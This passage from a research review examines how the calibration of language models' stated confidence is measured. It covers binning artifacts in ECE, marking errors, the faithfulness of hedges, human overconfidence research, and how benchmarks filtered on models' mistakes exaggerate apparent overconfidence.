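| Professional law | 0.397 | 0.260 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
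| Date understanding | 0.234 | 0.170 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| StrategyQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.220 | 0.233 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Business ethics | 0.300 | 0.207 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

These gains show that GPT-3.5's answers to GSM8K contained a good deal of information about its errors that its stated confidence left out. Agreement between answers is a different signal from stated confidence, though, so the gains aren't evidence that the model had learned to describe its doubts. The gain was much smaller in law, perhaps because a model with a mistaken belief repeats it in every sample.

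Small changes in wording seem to matter less in newer models. *Look It Up* (2025) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 queries, using two equivalent requests for a confidence between 0 and 1. The two sets of replies had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.88. This is better evidence that discrimination is stable than that calibration is, because a wording that added 0.1 to every reply would leave the correlation unchanged.

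### Before or after the answer

Researchers can ask a model for its confidence before or after it answers. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared the two in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models. Asking afterwards usually gave better results, most clearly in mathematics. For the two closed models, ECE on mathematics fell from 0.29 to 0.21 and AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77. The open models improved less, with ECE falling from 0.33 to 0.28 and AUROC rising from 0.59 to 0.62. In logic, however, the closed models' AUROC was higher when they were asked before answering.

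*CALIBER* (2026) explains that confidence stated before reasoning estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, while confidence stated afterwards estimates how likely a particular answer is to be right. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, the correct confidence beforehand is 60% on every attempt. Afterwards, a model that could recognise its mistakes would state high confidence on the six correct attempts and low confidence on the other four. Comparing two training stages is therefore unfair if the model states its confidence before reasoning at one stage and after answering at the other.

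### Why reasoning spoils token probabilities

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of its final answer no longer measures its uncertainty about the question. Once it has written "so the answer is C" in its reasoning, it will almost certainly give C as its final answer, however uncertain the reasoning was.

The model's overall probability of answering C to a question $x$ is an average over all the reasoning texts $r$ it might write:

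$$p(C \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\; p(C \mid x, r)$$

Suppose a model's reasoning leads to C in six of every ten samples and to B in the other four. The probability that the model answers C is 60%. But a researcher who reads the probability of the answer letter at the end of one sample will find nearly 100% for either C or B. The researcher can recover the 60% by sampling many complete answers.

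*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of reasoning in seven models on MMLU. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen letter in every model, and more for wrong answers than for right ones. ECE rose in five of the seven, for example from 0.11 to 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B. It fell slightly in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy had improved. On the questions where a model chose the same letter with and without reasoning, ECE rose in all seven, so the increase didn't depend on the model changing its answer.

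Confidence can still carry some information about correctness. In one example from the study, a model reasoned its way to a wrong option and gave it 94%, compared with more than 99% after correct reasoning. But such a small difference is a poor basis for measuring calibration. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) likewise reports token-probability confidences above 0.8 for both right and wrong answers, and a calibration error that grew as the reasoning went on.

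Differences in how models answer can easily distort a study of preference training. If the base model answers immediately with a letter and the preference-trained model writes an explanation first, the trained model's probabilities will look more extreme even if training has changed nothing else.

### The response scale

Many of the patterns from 2023 persist in newer models. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common numbers, mostly round ones, made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right. Yet the six models' AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, much higher than those Xiong and colleagues found, although the question sets differed. Small models may not have improved as much. According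 to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time if the prompt asks only for a percentage.

Dai and Wang then changed the scale. Every model had a lower ECE on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2's fell from 0.08 to 0.05, and Gemini's from 0.15 to 0.11. When the scale ran from 60 ("no confidence") to 100, the models adapted poorly and kept answering near the top. Replies are scored by their position on the scale, with no correction for this habit, so a reply of 95 counts as 95% on the usual scale but as (95 − 60)/40 = 87.5% on this one. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's replies fell outside the permitted range.

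Verbal scales leave even more to the researcher, who must decide what probability each label stands for. Lin and colleagues count the highest of five labels as 90%. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) counts the highest of ten as 95%, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues count the highest of seven, "very high", as 100%. A model that always chose the top label and was right 90% of the time would have an ECE of 0, 0.05 or 0.10 under these three conversions, respectively.

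### How expected calibration error can mislead

ECE compares average confidence with accuracy within each bin, so overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel if they fall into the same bin. Suppose a model states 85% confidence for half its answers and gets 95% of them right, then states 90% for the other half and gets 80% right. Its confidence is off by ten points in each half. If the bin from 80% to 90% includes 90%, all the answers fall into it, average confidence and accuracy are both 87.5%, and ECE is 0. If 90% falls into the next bin, ECE is 0.10.

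Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how answers are binned, especially for models that use only a few round numbers, because a small change in a bin's edge can move a large share of their answers into a different bin. Dai and Wang recalculated ECE on the same MMLU replies and found that, for GPT-5.2 on the 0–100 scale, it was 0.082 with ten bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. They also compared bins of equal width with bins that each held the same number of answers.

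| | Equal width, 0–100 scale | Equal width, 0–20 scale | Equal count, 0–100 scale | Equal count, 0–20 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.082 | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.115 | 0.082 | 0.078 | 0.075 |

The shorter scale appears to reduce ECE by about 0.03 with equal-width bins, but by only 0.003 for both models with equal-count bins. About nine-tenths of the apparent improvement therefore depends on how the researchers drew the bins. Dai and Wang also found better discrimination on the 0–20 scale using meta-d′, which compares how often confidence exceeds a threshold for right and wrong answers. That result doesn't depend on bins but does depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, for instance, 19 out of 20 counts as confident but 9 out of 10 does not.

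Small samples also push ECE upwards, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy add to it in either direction. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 20 answers at each of five confidence levels (55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%) has an expected ECE of about 0.07. If it gave all 100 answers at 95%, its expected ECE would be only about 0.02, because a single large group leaves less room for chance.

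This bias raises measured ECE more for models that use more of the scale. If preference training moved a model from the five levels to the single level and its accuracy rose to match, its measured ECE would probably fall even though it was perfectly calibrated before and after. With 10,000 answers, the expected values are ten times smaller, so the bias hardly matters.

The Brier score avoids these problems because it needs no bins. When a model states only a few different confidence values, researchers can also compare confidence with accuracy at each one.

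### Mistakes in marking

All these scores assume that the answer key and the marking are correct. Marking multiple-choice questions mostly requires finding the chosen letter. With free text, a program or another model has to decide whether "the Netherlands" matches "Holland", and it will sometimes get this wrong.

Marking right answers as wrong makes a model look overconfident. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, but the marker rejects five of them. Measured accuracy falls to 85%, and the overconfidence score rises by five points. The effect on discrimination is larger. Even if the model gave every right answer more confidence than every wrong one, a third of the answers marked wrong would be right. If the marker rejected those at random, AUROC would fall from 1 to about 0.83. Marking errors lower measured discrimination most in accurate models, because those models make few real errors.

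Dai and Wang's GSM8K results may contain such a problem. They report an accuracy of 78% for GPT-5.2, but GPT-4 solved 93.6% of the problems in Xiong and colleagues' tests. The newer model is unlikely to be worse at school mathematics, so the prompt or the marking may be at fault. GPT-5.2's ECE on these problems was 0.09, so its mean confidence was at most 87%. If the marking was at fault and GPT-5.2 solved as many problems as GPT-4, it was underconfident.

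Preference training changes how a model writes, which can change how often its answers are misgraded. An assistant may put a correct answer in a long sentence that a simple text match rejects, while a base model may give the answer and then continue with an invented question. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that open-ended writing poses a more basic problem, because researchers don't yet agree on what counts as a correct response or as the model's confidence in it.

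### Numbers and hedges

Most users never ask for a number, so they see the model's doubt only in hedges such as "probably" or "I think". Researchers can convert these hedges into numbers in the same ways they convert verbal confidence labels. They can also have a second model read the phrase in context and score it, as *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes. That model's score may not match a human reader's judgment. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds that language models put probability words in much the same order as people do, but do not match people's calibration.

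*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared hedges, stated numbers and token probabilities in 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A Llama 4 model judged the hedges. On average, hedges gave better calibration and discrimination than either of the other signals. But some small models got good discrimination scores partly because they often ignored the required format. The judge rated those responses as uncertain, and many of them were also wrong.

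The same study found that post-training improved calibration and discrimination for all three signals in the Qwen3 models, which seems to contradict most of the evidence so far. Differences in method explain some of the disagreement. Tao and colleagues calculated token probability over the whole response, including its reasoning, so their measure reflects how predictable the wording was to the model, whereas earlier studies measured the probability of an answer letter. Tao and colleagues also excluded responses in the wrong format, which could remove different questions for a base model and an assistant. Higher accuracy after training would also reduce ECE if confidence was already high. Even so, the result is a warning against assuming that post-training harms calibration for every signal and every way of measuring it.

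### Whether hedges match the model's own uncertainty

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, asked whether models hedge when they are uncertain, regardless of whether they are right. They split a response into $N$ claims. For each claim $A_n$, a judge model rated how decisive the wording was, from 0 to 1. The model's internal confidence was the share of 20 further responses that supported the claim, with half credit for unclear cases. The faithfulness of the response is

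$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl|\text{decisiveness}(A_n) - \text{confidence}(A_n)\bigr|$$

If a model states without hedging that Obama was born in 1961 but only half its other responses agree, that claim scores 0.5. To compare models, Liu and colleagues averaged the scores over ten bins of internal confidence, so that a model couldn't score well just by being certain most of the time. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5 if its internal confidence is spread evenly across the whole range.

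When not asked to express uncertainty, nearly all of the 16 models averaged around 0.5 or below. The study included several stages of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI.

| | No request to express uncertainty | Best request for each question set |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| After DPO | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Final model, after RLVR | 0.38 | 0.55 |

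DPO did not change the average, but without a request, faithfulness rose on five of the ten question sets and fell on four, including a drop from 0.45 to 0.28 on MMLU. Liu and colleagues describe steady improvement through the three stages, but the improvement appears only in the column for the best requests. Those figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each request by its score on the same questions.

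Faithfulness differs from calibration. A model that has learned a misconception may give the same wrong answer in all 20 responses and state it without a hedge. It would get a perfect faithfulness score while misleading its users every time. Because the measure averages over bins, it is also largely unaffected by whether internal confidence is too high. If DPO made a model's responses agree more often without making them more accurate, the model's faithfulness score could stay the same. For the DPO version of Tulu 3, faithfulness tended to be higher on question sets where internal confidence was worse calibrated, with a rank correlation of 0.52 between faithfulness and ECE.

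The measure also relies on a judge whose ratings of decisiveness correlated imperfectly with human ratings (at about 0.67), and on 20 further responses generated by beam search. Beam search looks for the most probable texts instead of drawing at random, so the agreement among these responses may overstate the model's confidence. The Tulu 3 result is therefore good evidence that DPO did not change the average match between hedging and consistency in one model, but it is weak evidence about whether DPO made that model's confidence a better or worse guide to correctness.

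### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A before-and-after comparison should use checkpoints of one model separated by a single training stage, as Nakkiran and colleagues did with the base, SFT and DPO versions of Mistral-7B. They prompted all three versions with five worked examples and sampled, grouped and marked the answers in the same way. They used a version of ECE that smooths over nearby confidences instead of sorting them into bins.

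When comparing token probabilities between the base model and the assistant, researchers should either record the probability of the answer before any reasoning or sample complete responses from both. For stated confidence, they need to use the same request and response scale for both models, and put the request in the same place, before or after the answer. Base models usually need worked examples to follow the request, in which case the assistant should get them too. The confidences in those examples should vary, since a model may copy a number it has seen. It also makes sense to test the assistant both with its chat template and with the base model's plain prompt.

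Both models should answer the same questions, and the main score should cover the answers they chose, not every option listed. If some replies are unusable, the results should include their share and a comparison limited to questions that both models answered properly. Someone should also check a sample of each model's marked answers by hand to see whether the marker is harsher on one style of writing.

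When each checkpoint answers for itself, their accuracy can differ. A second test can remove the influence of accuracy by having both checkpoints rate the same answers. If their ratings differ, training has changed how the model judges answers as well as which answers it gives. Presenting the answers to both checkpoints as the user's would prevent a model's extra confidence in its own responses from affecting the ratings.

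The results should include accuracy, the Brier score and AUROC as well as ECE, with an estimate of how much each difference could be due to chance. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues estimated this for the difference in ECE between answers attributed to the model and answers attributed to the user. They resampled the questions 1,000 times, keeping the two results for each question together, and recalculated the difference each time. The same method would show whether a change of a few hundredths between two checkpoints is larger than the noise.

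## Does the choice of test questions create overconfidence?

A set of questions can make a person or a model look overconfident if its compiler favoured misleading questions. In research on people, this selection explains much, but not all, of the overconfidence that psychologists once blamed on faulty reasoning. It matters for language models because the makers of several well-known tests deliberately kept questions that models had answered wrongly.

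### Good cues and misleading questions

In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) proposed a theory of where people's confidence comes from. Suppose people are asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants. Those who remember both populations answer directly and feel certain. Everyone else has to infer the answer from a cue, a fact that tends to correlate with population among German cities. One cue is whether a city has a soccer team in the Bundesliga, the top national league.

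A cue's validity is how often it points to the right answer when it tells the two options apart. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the soccer cue had a validity of 91% in the 1988/89 season, meaning that when only one city in a pair had a team, that city was the larger one that often.

According to the theory, people try cues one at a time, starting with the most valid, and stop at the first one that separates the two options. Neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had a Bundesliga team, so a person would move on to another cue, such as Bonn's status as the capital. People then choose the city the cue favours and state the cue's validity as their confidence. If no cue helps, they guess and say 50%.

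People who have learned the validities correctly will be well calibrated on pairs of cities drawn at random. Suppose the soccer cue separates the cities in 100 such pairs. It gives the right answer in 91, which matches a stated confidence of 91%. Now suppose a test-maker finds the nine exceptions more interesting and keeps all nine, along with only 11 of the other 91 pairs. People using the cue will still be 91% confident but will get only 11 of the 20 questions right, or 55%.

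The choice of questions can also produce underconfidence. In *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage give the example of judging which of two large US cities has more inhabitants by whether it has one of the world's busiest airports. Among the 50 largest cities, this cue has a validity of only 60%, meaning that when just one city in a pair has such an airport, that city is the larger one 60% of the time. The cue fails for Atlanta and Baltimore, because Atlanta has such an airport but Baltimore had more inhabitants. A test with too many pairs like this one produces overconfidence, and a test with too few produces underconfidence.

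Quiz-writers have good reason to favour questions with unexpected answers, since a question that everyone answers correctly reveals little about anyone's knowledge. Gigerenzer and colleagues note that a quiz may ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, but is unlikely to ask the same about Berlin and Rome. They knew of no earlier confidence study that had drawn its questions at random from a defined population.

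### Two experiments with German cities

To test the theory, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 of the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked 80 students about all 300 pairs. The same students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. In a second experiment, 97 other students answered the general-knowledge questions and 210 questions about a new random draw of 21 cities. The researchers explicitly told this second group that the probability they gave for a set of answers should match the percentage of those answers that were correct.

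| | Mean confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, general knowledge | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 points |
| Experiment 1, random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |
| Experiment 2, general knowledge | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 points |
| Experiment 2, random city pairs | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 points |

Overconfidence disappeared on the random city questions in the first experiment and mostly disappeared in the second, where 60 of the 97 students were still overconfident on those questions, compared with 92 on the general-knowledge questions. In the first experiment, the researchers also warned half of the students about overconfidence and offered half of them a prize for the best performance, but neither measure reduced overconfidence.

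The near-zero averages hide some miscalibration. When students in the first experiment were 100% sure of an answer to a city question, they were right 90.8% of the time. At the bottom of the confidence scale, they were right more often than their stated confidence implied, and the two errors cancelled out in the average.

The wider range of subjects in the general-knowledge questions did not cause the difference. Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 of the city questions that were as hard as the 50 general-knowledge questions, and students were overconfident on those too, with a similar calibration curve. But choosing unusually hard questions from the random set also means choosing questions that students got wrong, so we cannot tell from this check whether selection or difficulty was responsible.

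The students also seemed to know that quizzes contain misleading questions. After every 50 questions, they estimated how many they had answered correctly. On the general-knowledge questions, where they had been too confident in individual answers, their estimates were too low by only about one on average. On the random city questions, their estimates were too low by about nine. According to the theory, people base such estimates on earlier quizzes, most of which were difficult, so they expect some questions to mislead them but do not know which.

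### Were the random questions simply easier?

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the two sets of questions differed in difficulty as well as in how they were chosen. Students got about 72% of the random city questions right but only 53% of the general-knowledge questions. People tend to be more overconfident on harder sets of questions, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect, and the experiments might only have reproduced that effect.

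*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1992) summarises their own explanation of the effect. People judge mainly by how strong the evidence looks, such as how warm a letter of recommendation is, and too little by its weight, such as the writer's credibility. They therefore become overconfident when evidence looks strong but deserves little weight. On this account, hard questions should produce overconfidence even if nobody has selected them.

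A single pair of question sets could not settle the matter, so Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, gathered the available results on two-option general-knowledge questions. They counted a set as representative only if the study had defined a population and drawn from it at random, and counted all others as selected.

| | 95 selected sets | 35 representative sets |
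|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Proportion correct | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Overconfidence score | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Average size of the score, ignoring its sign | 0.10 | 0.03 |

People were equally confident on both kinds of question set, but they were right less often on the selected sets. The 1991 theory predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if people failed to notice how hard the questions were.

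To separate the explanations, Juslin and colleagues compared the representative sets on which people got less than 70% right with selected sets of the same average accuracy, 0.65. Overconfidence was 0.10 in the 29 selected sets and 0.05 in the 12 representative ones, each with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.02. Difficulty therefore cannot explain the whole difference in overconfidence.

The comparison does not fully support the 1991 theory either. The theory predicts no overconfidence on a representative set, however hard, but half of the overconfidence remained among these hard sets. The effect of selection could be somewhat larger than these figures suggest, because some of the "selected" sets may have been nearly random samples from papers that did not describe how the questions were chosen. However, Juslin and colleagues' own laboratory supplied 17 of the 35 representative sets, but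 results from other laboratories were similar.

### What random sampling leaves behind

The best-known critics of the theory wrote before this review. *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (Brenner, Koehler and colleagues, 1996) cites an experiment in which Griffin and Tversky drew pairs of US states at random. When people judged which state had more inhabitants, they were 75% confident and 68% correct. They were more overconfident when judging voting rates and education levels, where their accuracy was about chance.

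Brenner and colleagues also looked more closely at about 25 randomly drawn sets of questions from Juslin's laboratory. On average, people were well calibrated. But they were overconfident on all five sets where they got at most 65% right, by an average of 7 points, and underconfident on all four sets where they got more than 78% right, by an average of 5 points. In *Brunswikian and Thurstonian Origins of Bias in Probability Assessment* (1997), Juslin and two co-authors acknowledged a moderate hard–easy effect that the original theory could not explain, and suggested two additions to the theory. People may learn a cue's validity from too few examples, and they may make random errors when turning their confidence into a number.

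Defenders of the theory can reply that it applies only to subjects people know from experience, and few people have much experience comparing voting rates between states. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because defenders can attribute any overconfidence on a random sample to an unfamiliar subject.

A cleaner test keeps the sampling method the same and changes only the difficulty. *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic* (Hoffrage, 2011) reports such a test, in which 100 students compared pairs of people from a list of 286 famous names. In one set of questions, they said who had been born earlier, and in the other, who had lived longer, which is much harder.

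| | Mean confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was born earlier? | 76.8% | 73.5% | 3.3 points |
| Who lived longer? | 62.3% | 57.1% | 5.2 points |

The students' confidence fell almost as much as their accuracy, so they noticed which questions were harder. This is evidence against the view that difficulty alone drives overconfidence. The students were slightly overconfident on both sets, which fits the 1991 theory better, although that theory predicts no overconfidence.

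Another of Hoffrage's experiments shows that selection and difficulty together do not fully explain overconfidence. German students compared pairs of German cities and pairs of US cities, with both sets drawn in the same way. They got 76% right in each set, but they were slightly overconfident about the German cities (79.5% confidence) and slightly underconfident about the US ones (72.3%). Familiarity seems to have raised their confidence without making them more accurate.

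Other critics argued that people are still overconfident when researchers allow for random error in their answers. Budescu and two co-authors (1997) found clearly more overconfidence than random error would produce in people who were otherwise perfectly calibrated. Juslin and colleagues count that study among those that used difficult questions, so it does not show what would happen with easier ones. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, also found an overall bias towards overconfidence. The bias was small on questions with two options and much larger when people had to give a range that should contain the true number with a stated probability.

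Question selection therefore explains most of people's average overconfidence on two-option questions about general knowledge. It explains less of their overconfidence on hard subjects and much less in other question formats. The same mechanism applies directly to models, but models are usually asked for their confidence on open-ended or four-option questions, so we cannot use the human results to estimate how large the effect is in models.

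### What a filter does to a model's calibration

A test builder can select questions far more harshly than a quiz-writer who relies on intuition, by running a model and keeping only the questions it gets wrong. Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. Each states 80% confidence in every answer and gets 800 right, so both are perfectly calibrated. Model B misses 120 of the 200 questions that model A misses, and 80 others.

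On a test made only of A's 200 misses, A gets none right and B gets 80, or 40%, but both are still 80% confident. Their overconfidence scores are now 0.80 and 0.40, although neither model has changed. On the 800 discarded questions, B would be right 90% of the time and therefore underconfident.

The size of the effect on B depends on how many of its mistakes it shares with A.

| A's 200 misses that B also misses | B's accuracy on the filtered test | B's overconfidence score |
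|---|---|---|
| 40, as expected if their mistakes were unrelated | 80% | 0 |
| 120 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0% | 0.80 |

The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem. If a model is calibrated before the filter, then among the answers to which it gives confidence $p$,

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid p, \text{kept}) = p \times \frac{\Pr(\text{kept} \mid \text{right}, p)}{\Pr(\text{kept} \mid p)}$$

The filter kept 200 of the 1,000 questions, including 80 of the 800 that model B answered correctly. Model B's accuracy therefore fell from 0.8 on all the questions to 80/200 = 0.4 on the filtered test. A calibrated model stays calibrated on the filtered test only if, at each confidence level, the filter is equally likely to keep questions the model answered correctly and questions it answered incorrectly.

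A test can therefore be hard without making calibrated models look overconfident. If a model states 50% confidence on chemistry questions and gets half of them right, it will be calibrated on a test of only chemistry questions. Calibrated models look overconfident when the test questions are selected for mistakes that the models' stated confidence did not reflect.

A really did give those 200 wrong answers with 80% confidence, so the filtered test is useful for studying confident errors. But it cannot show how common such errors are, and it cannot measure A's discrimination, because it includes none of A's right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

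### Tests built from models' mistakes

Lin, Hilton and Evans built TruthfulQA (2021) by writing questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, testing them on GPT-3, and dropping most of the ones it answered correctly. This left 437 questions. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, which they didn't test on the model. A little over half of the questions were therefore filtered using GPT-3's answers, and the rest reflect what the researchers expected a model to get wrong.

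The assistants that Tian and colleagues tested in 2023 were much worse calibrated on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA. Only TruthfulQA's questions had been filtered against a language model, GPT-3. This filtering would produce such a gap, but it may not be the main reason for it. Widely repeated claims are usually true, so repetition in the training text is a good cue to truth, but it fails for misconceptions. Questions about misconceptions, like those in TruthfulQA, would probably mislead models even without filtering.

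The large base models that Kadavath and colleagues tested were well calibrated on TruthfulQA in multiple-choice format, so filtering questions based on GPT-3's mistakes evidently does not make every other model look overconfident.

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has a milder filter. Its question writers saw four answers from OpenAI models to each of the 4,326 questions and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. A question that a model usually gets right can pass this filter because one of the four answers happened to be wrong. If a model answers such a question correctly in 80% of attempts and states 80% confidence, it will still be right 80% of the time on a fresh attempt, so the filter creates no overconfidence. The filter does create overconfidence when a model keeps making the same mistake and states high confidence each time.

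The SimpleQA paper (Wei et al.) plots stated confidence against accuracy for four OpenAI models but does not report a single calibration error. All four models were overconfident, though the larger ones were less so. The filter had kept questions that other models from the same company answered incorrectly, so the four probably shared some of those mistakes.

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions that Phan and colleagues published in 2025, has the strictest filter of the three. Contributors put each question to several leading assistants, and it went on to human reviewers only if the assistants failed it, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 passed this filter.

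On the full exam, every model in the original paper got less than 10% right and had a calibration error above 70%. Calibration error here is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. In the exam's public results for models released later in 2025, GPT-5 got about 25% right with a calibration error of 50%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 22% right with an error of 72%.

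The errors in the original paper are weak evidence of how overconfident those models were in general. In roughly four out of five attempts, the assistants did well enough for the filter to reject the question. Calibration errors over all the attempts would probably have been much smaller. Even the full set of attempts was not a random sample, because contributors were trying to defeat the models and could revise a question until it passed.

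But the filter does not fully explain the models' overconfidence. Many of the questions are plainly specialist, and a model that could judge its own limits well would be less confident on them. The results for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also suggest real differences between models. Their accuracy on the same questions was similar, so most of the 22-point gap between their calibration errors must come from their stated confidence.

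Overconfidence scores on this exam will also fall as models answer more questions correctly, even if their confidence doesn't change. A model that answers 70% of the questions correctly cannot have an overconfidence score above 0.30.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Giving the base model and the assistant the same questions removes one source of error, because neither gets a harder test. The comparison can still be unfair if the questions were filtered using a model that resembles one of the two.

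Suppose that model A in the example is an assistant and model B is the base model its developer trained it from. Both are perfectly calibrated on the full 1,000 questions, so training neither raised nor lowered overconfidence. But on the questions the assistant missed, the overconfidence score is 0.80 for the assistant and 0.40 for the base model, so training appears to have doubled overconfidence. If the test-maker had instead kept the questions the base model missed, the scores would be reversed, and training would appear to have halved it.

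The three tests could bias comparisons between base models and assistants in different directions. TruthfulQA filtered its questions using GPT-3, so it may make assistants built from GPT-3 look better relative to the original model. SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam used finished assistants as filters, so they may make assistants look worse relative to base models. The strength of these effects depends on how closely the filtering models' mistakes match those of the models under test. Models from different companies can share mistakes too, because they learn from much of the same text.

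Filtering with both models is fairer in this example. It keeps the 280 questions that at least one model misses, and each model gets 80 of those right, or 29%. Both models then have an overconfidence score of 0.51. The scores are correctly equal, but both are far too high. A better solution is to set aside a random sample of the candidate questions before filtering and report calibration on that sample as well.

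The choice of test questions is a poor explanation for most of the earlier evidence that preference training harms calibration. Much of that evidence comes from MMLU, whose questions come from exams and study materials written for people. GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on MMLU questions, but the post-trained version was not well calibrated on the same questions. If the questions were misleading enough to create overconfidence, the base model should have looked overconfident too. Comparisons on TruthfulQA deserve more caution, though the filter used to select its questions probably disadvantaged base and preference-trained models about equally when they came from families other than GPT, such as Llama and Mistral.

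### What would be representative for a model?

In the 1940s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik, whose ideas underlie the 1991 theory, complained of a "double standard" in sampling. As Dhami and colleagues explain, he saw psychologists choose their participants carefully and then generalise freely from whatever tasks they had given them. He preferred to define the population of situations and draw from it at random.

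Defining the population of questions is the hard part. Even for German cities, the result depends on the minimum size for including a city. Hoffrage compared four such minimums and found that the validity of one cue fell from 77% to 0%. Brenner and colleagues doubted that anyone could define a meaningful population of questions for a whole field of knowledge.

The training text is a language model's nearest equivalent of the environment in which a person learned their cues. Pretraining pushes a base model towards calibration on such text, but an assistant's users care about the questions they will ask it. A random sample of real users' questions would be a better test. Developers could draw one from their records, though many requests have no single correct answer, and the mix of requests changes over time.

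A model can even be calibrated across all its users and still mislead some of them. Suppose it states 85% confidence in every answer, and is right on 90% of 900 everyday questions and 40% of 100 specialist ones. Overall, it is right 85% of the time, which matches its stated confidence, but a lawyer who asks only the specialist questions will find it overconfident by 45 percentage points. Users also choose which questions to ask and which answers to check. Someone who turns to an assistant only after a web search has failed will ask harder questions than average, and someone who checks only the answers that look suspicious will find an unusually large share of errors.

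Questions about the future avoid part of the problem, because test-makers can't select the ones a model will get wrong before the outcomes are known. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates in which people were right less often when predicting basketball games than when answering general-knowledge questions, but were less overconfident about the games. Brenner and colleagues also recommend such tasks, but note that researchers have found overconfidence in some of them, including doctors' predictions of pneumonia and economists' forecasts of recessions. A test-maker can still skew such a test by choosing only events on which forecasters disagree.

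## Is the hard–easy effect more than a statistical artifact?

The hard–easy effect is partly a statistical artifact. In people's answers to two-option questions, most of it may disappear once researchers correct for how they measured it. In language models, the effect still appears in a test designed to avoid the main artifacts, and it is large in most models that don't reason at length. But the effect can't explain why calibration gets worse after preference training, because it predicts less overconfidence when accuracy rises.

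Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described the effect in 1977. People were overconfident on sets of general-knowledge questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. A common interpretation was that people adjust their confidence too little for difficulty. In 2000, Juslin and colleagues argued that the limits of the confidence scale, a link between the two plotted quantities, and regression towards the mean could each produce the same pattern without this bias.

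### How measurement can create the effect

On a two-option question, confidence runs from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Suppose that when people turn their confidence into a number, a quarter of their reports are ten points too high and a quarter are ten points too low, unless the limits of the scale prevent it. In the middle of the scale, these errors cancel. But someone who is certain can only err downward, and someone who is guessing can only err upward. A person who knows every answer will therefore report 97.5% on average and look underconfident, while a person who guesses every answer will report 52.5% on average and look overconfident.

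The overconfidence score is mean confidence minus accuracy, so plotting it against accuracy puts the same measurement on both axes. Bad luck that lowers measured accuracy therefore raises the score by the same amount. Juslin and colleagues call this link between the two quantities "linear dependency."

For example, a perfectly calibrated person is 75% sure of every answer and takes many 50-question tests. The person's accuracy varies between tests by chance, with a standard deviation of

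$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{50}} \approx 0.061$$

or about 6 points. About one test in six will have 34 or fewer right answers. With 34, accuracy is 68%, and the person looks overconfident by 7 points. About one test in six will have 41 or more, and with 41 the person looks underconfident by 7 points. All the tests lie on a line with a slope of −1, although the person has no bias and no test was harder than another.

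When two quantities are imperfectly correlated, cases with an extreme value of one tend to have a less extreme value of the other, an effect called regression towards the mean. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in 1994 that random error can therefore make the same answers look overconfident or underconfident, depending on how researchers group them.

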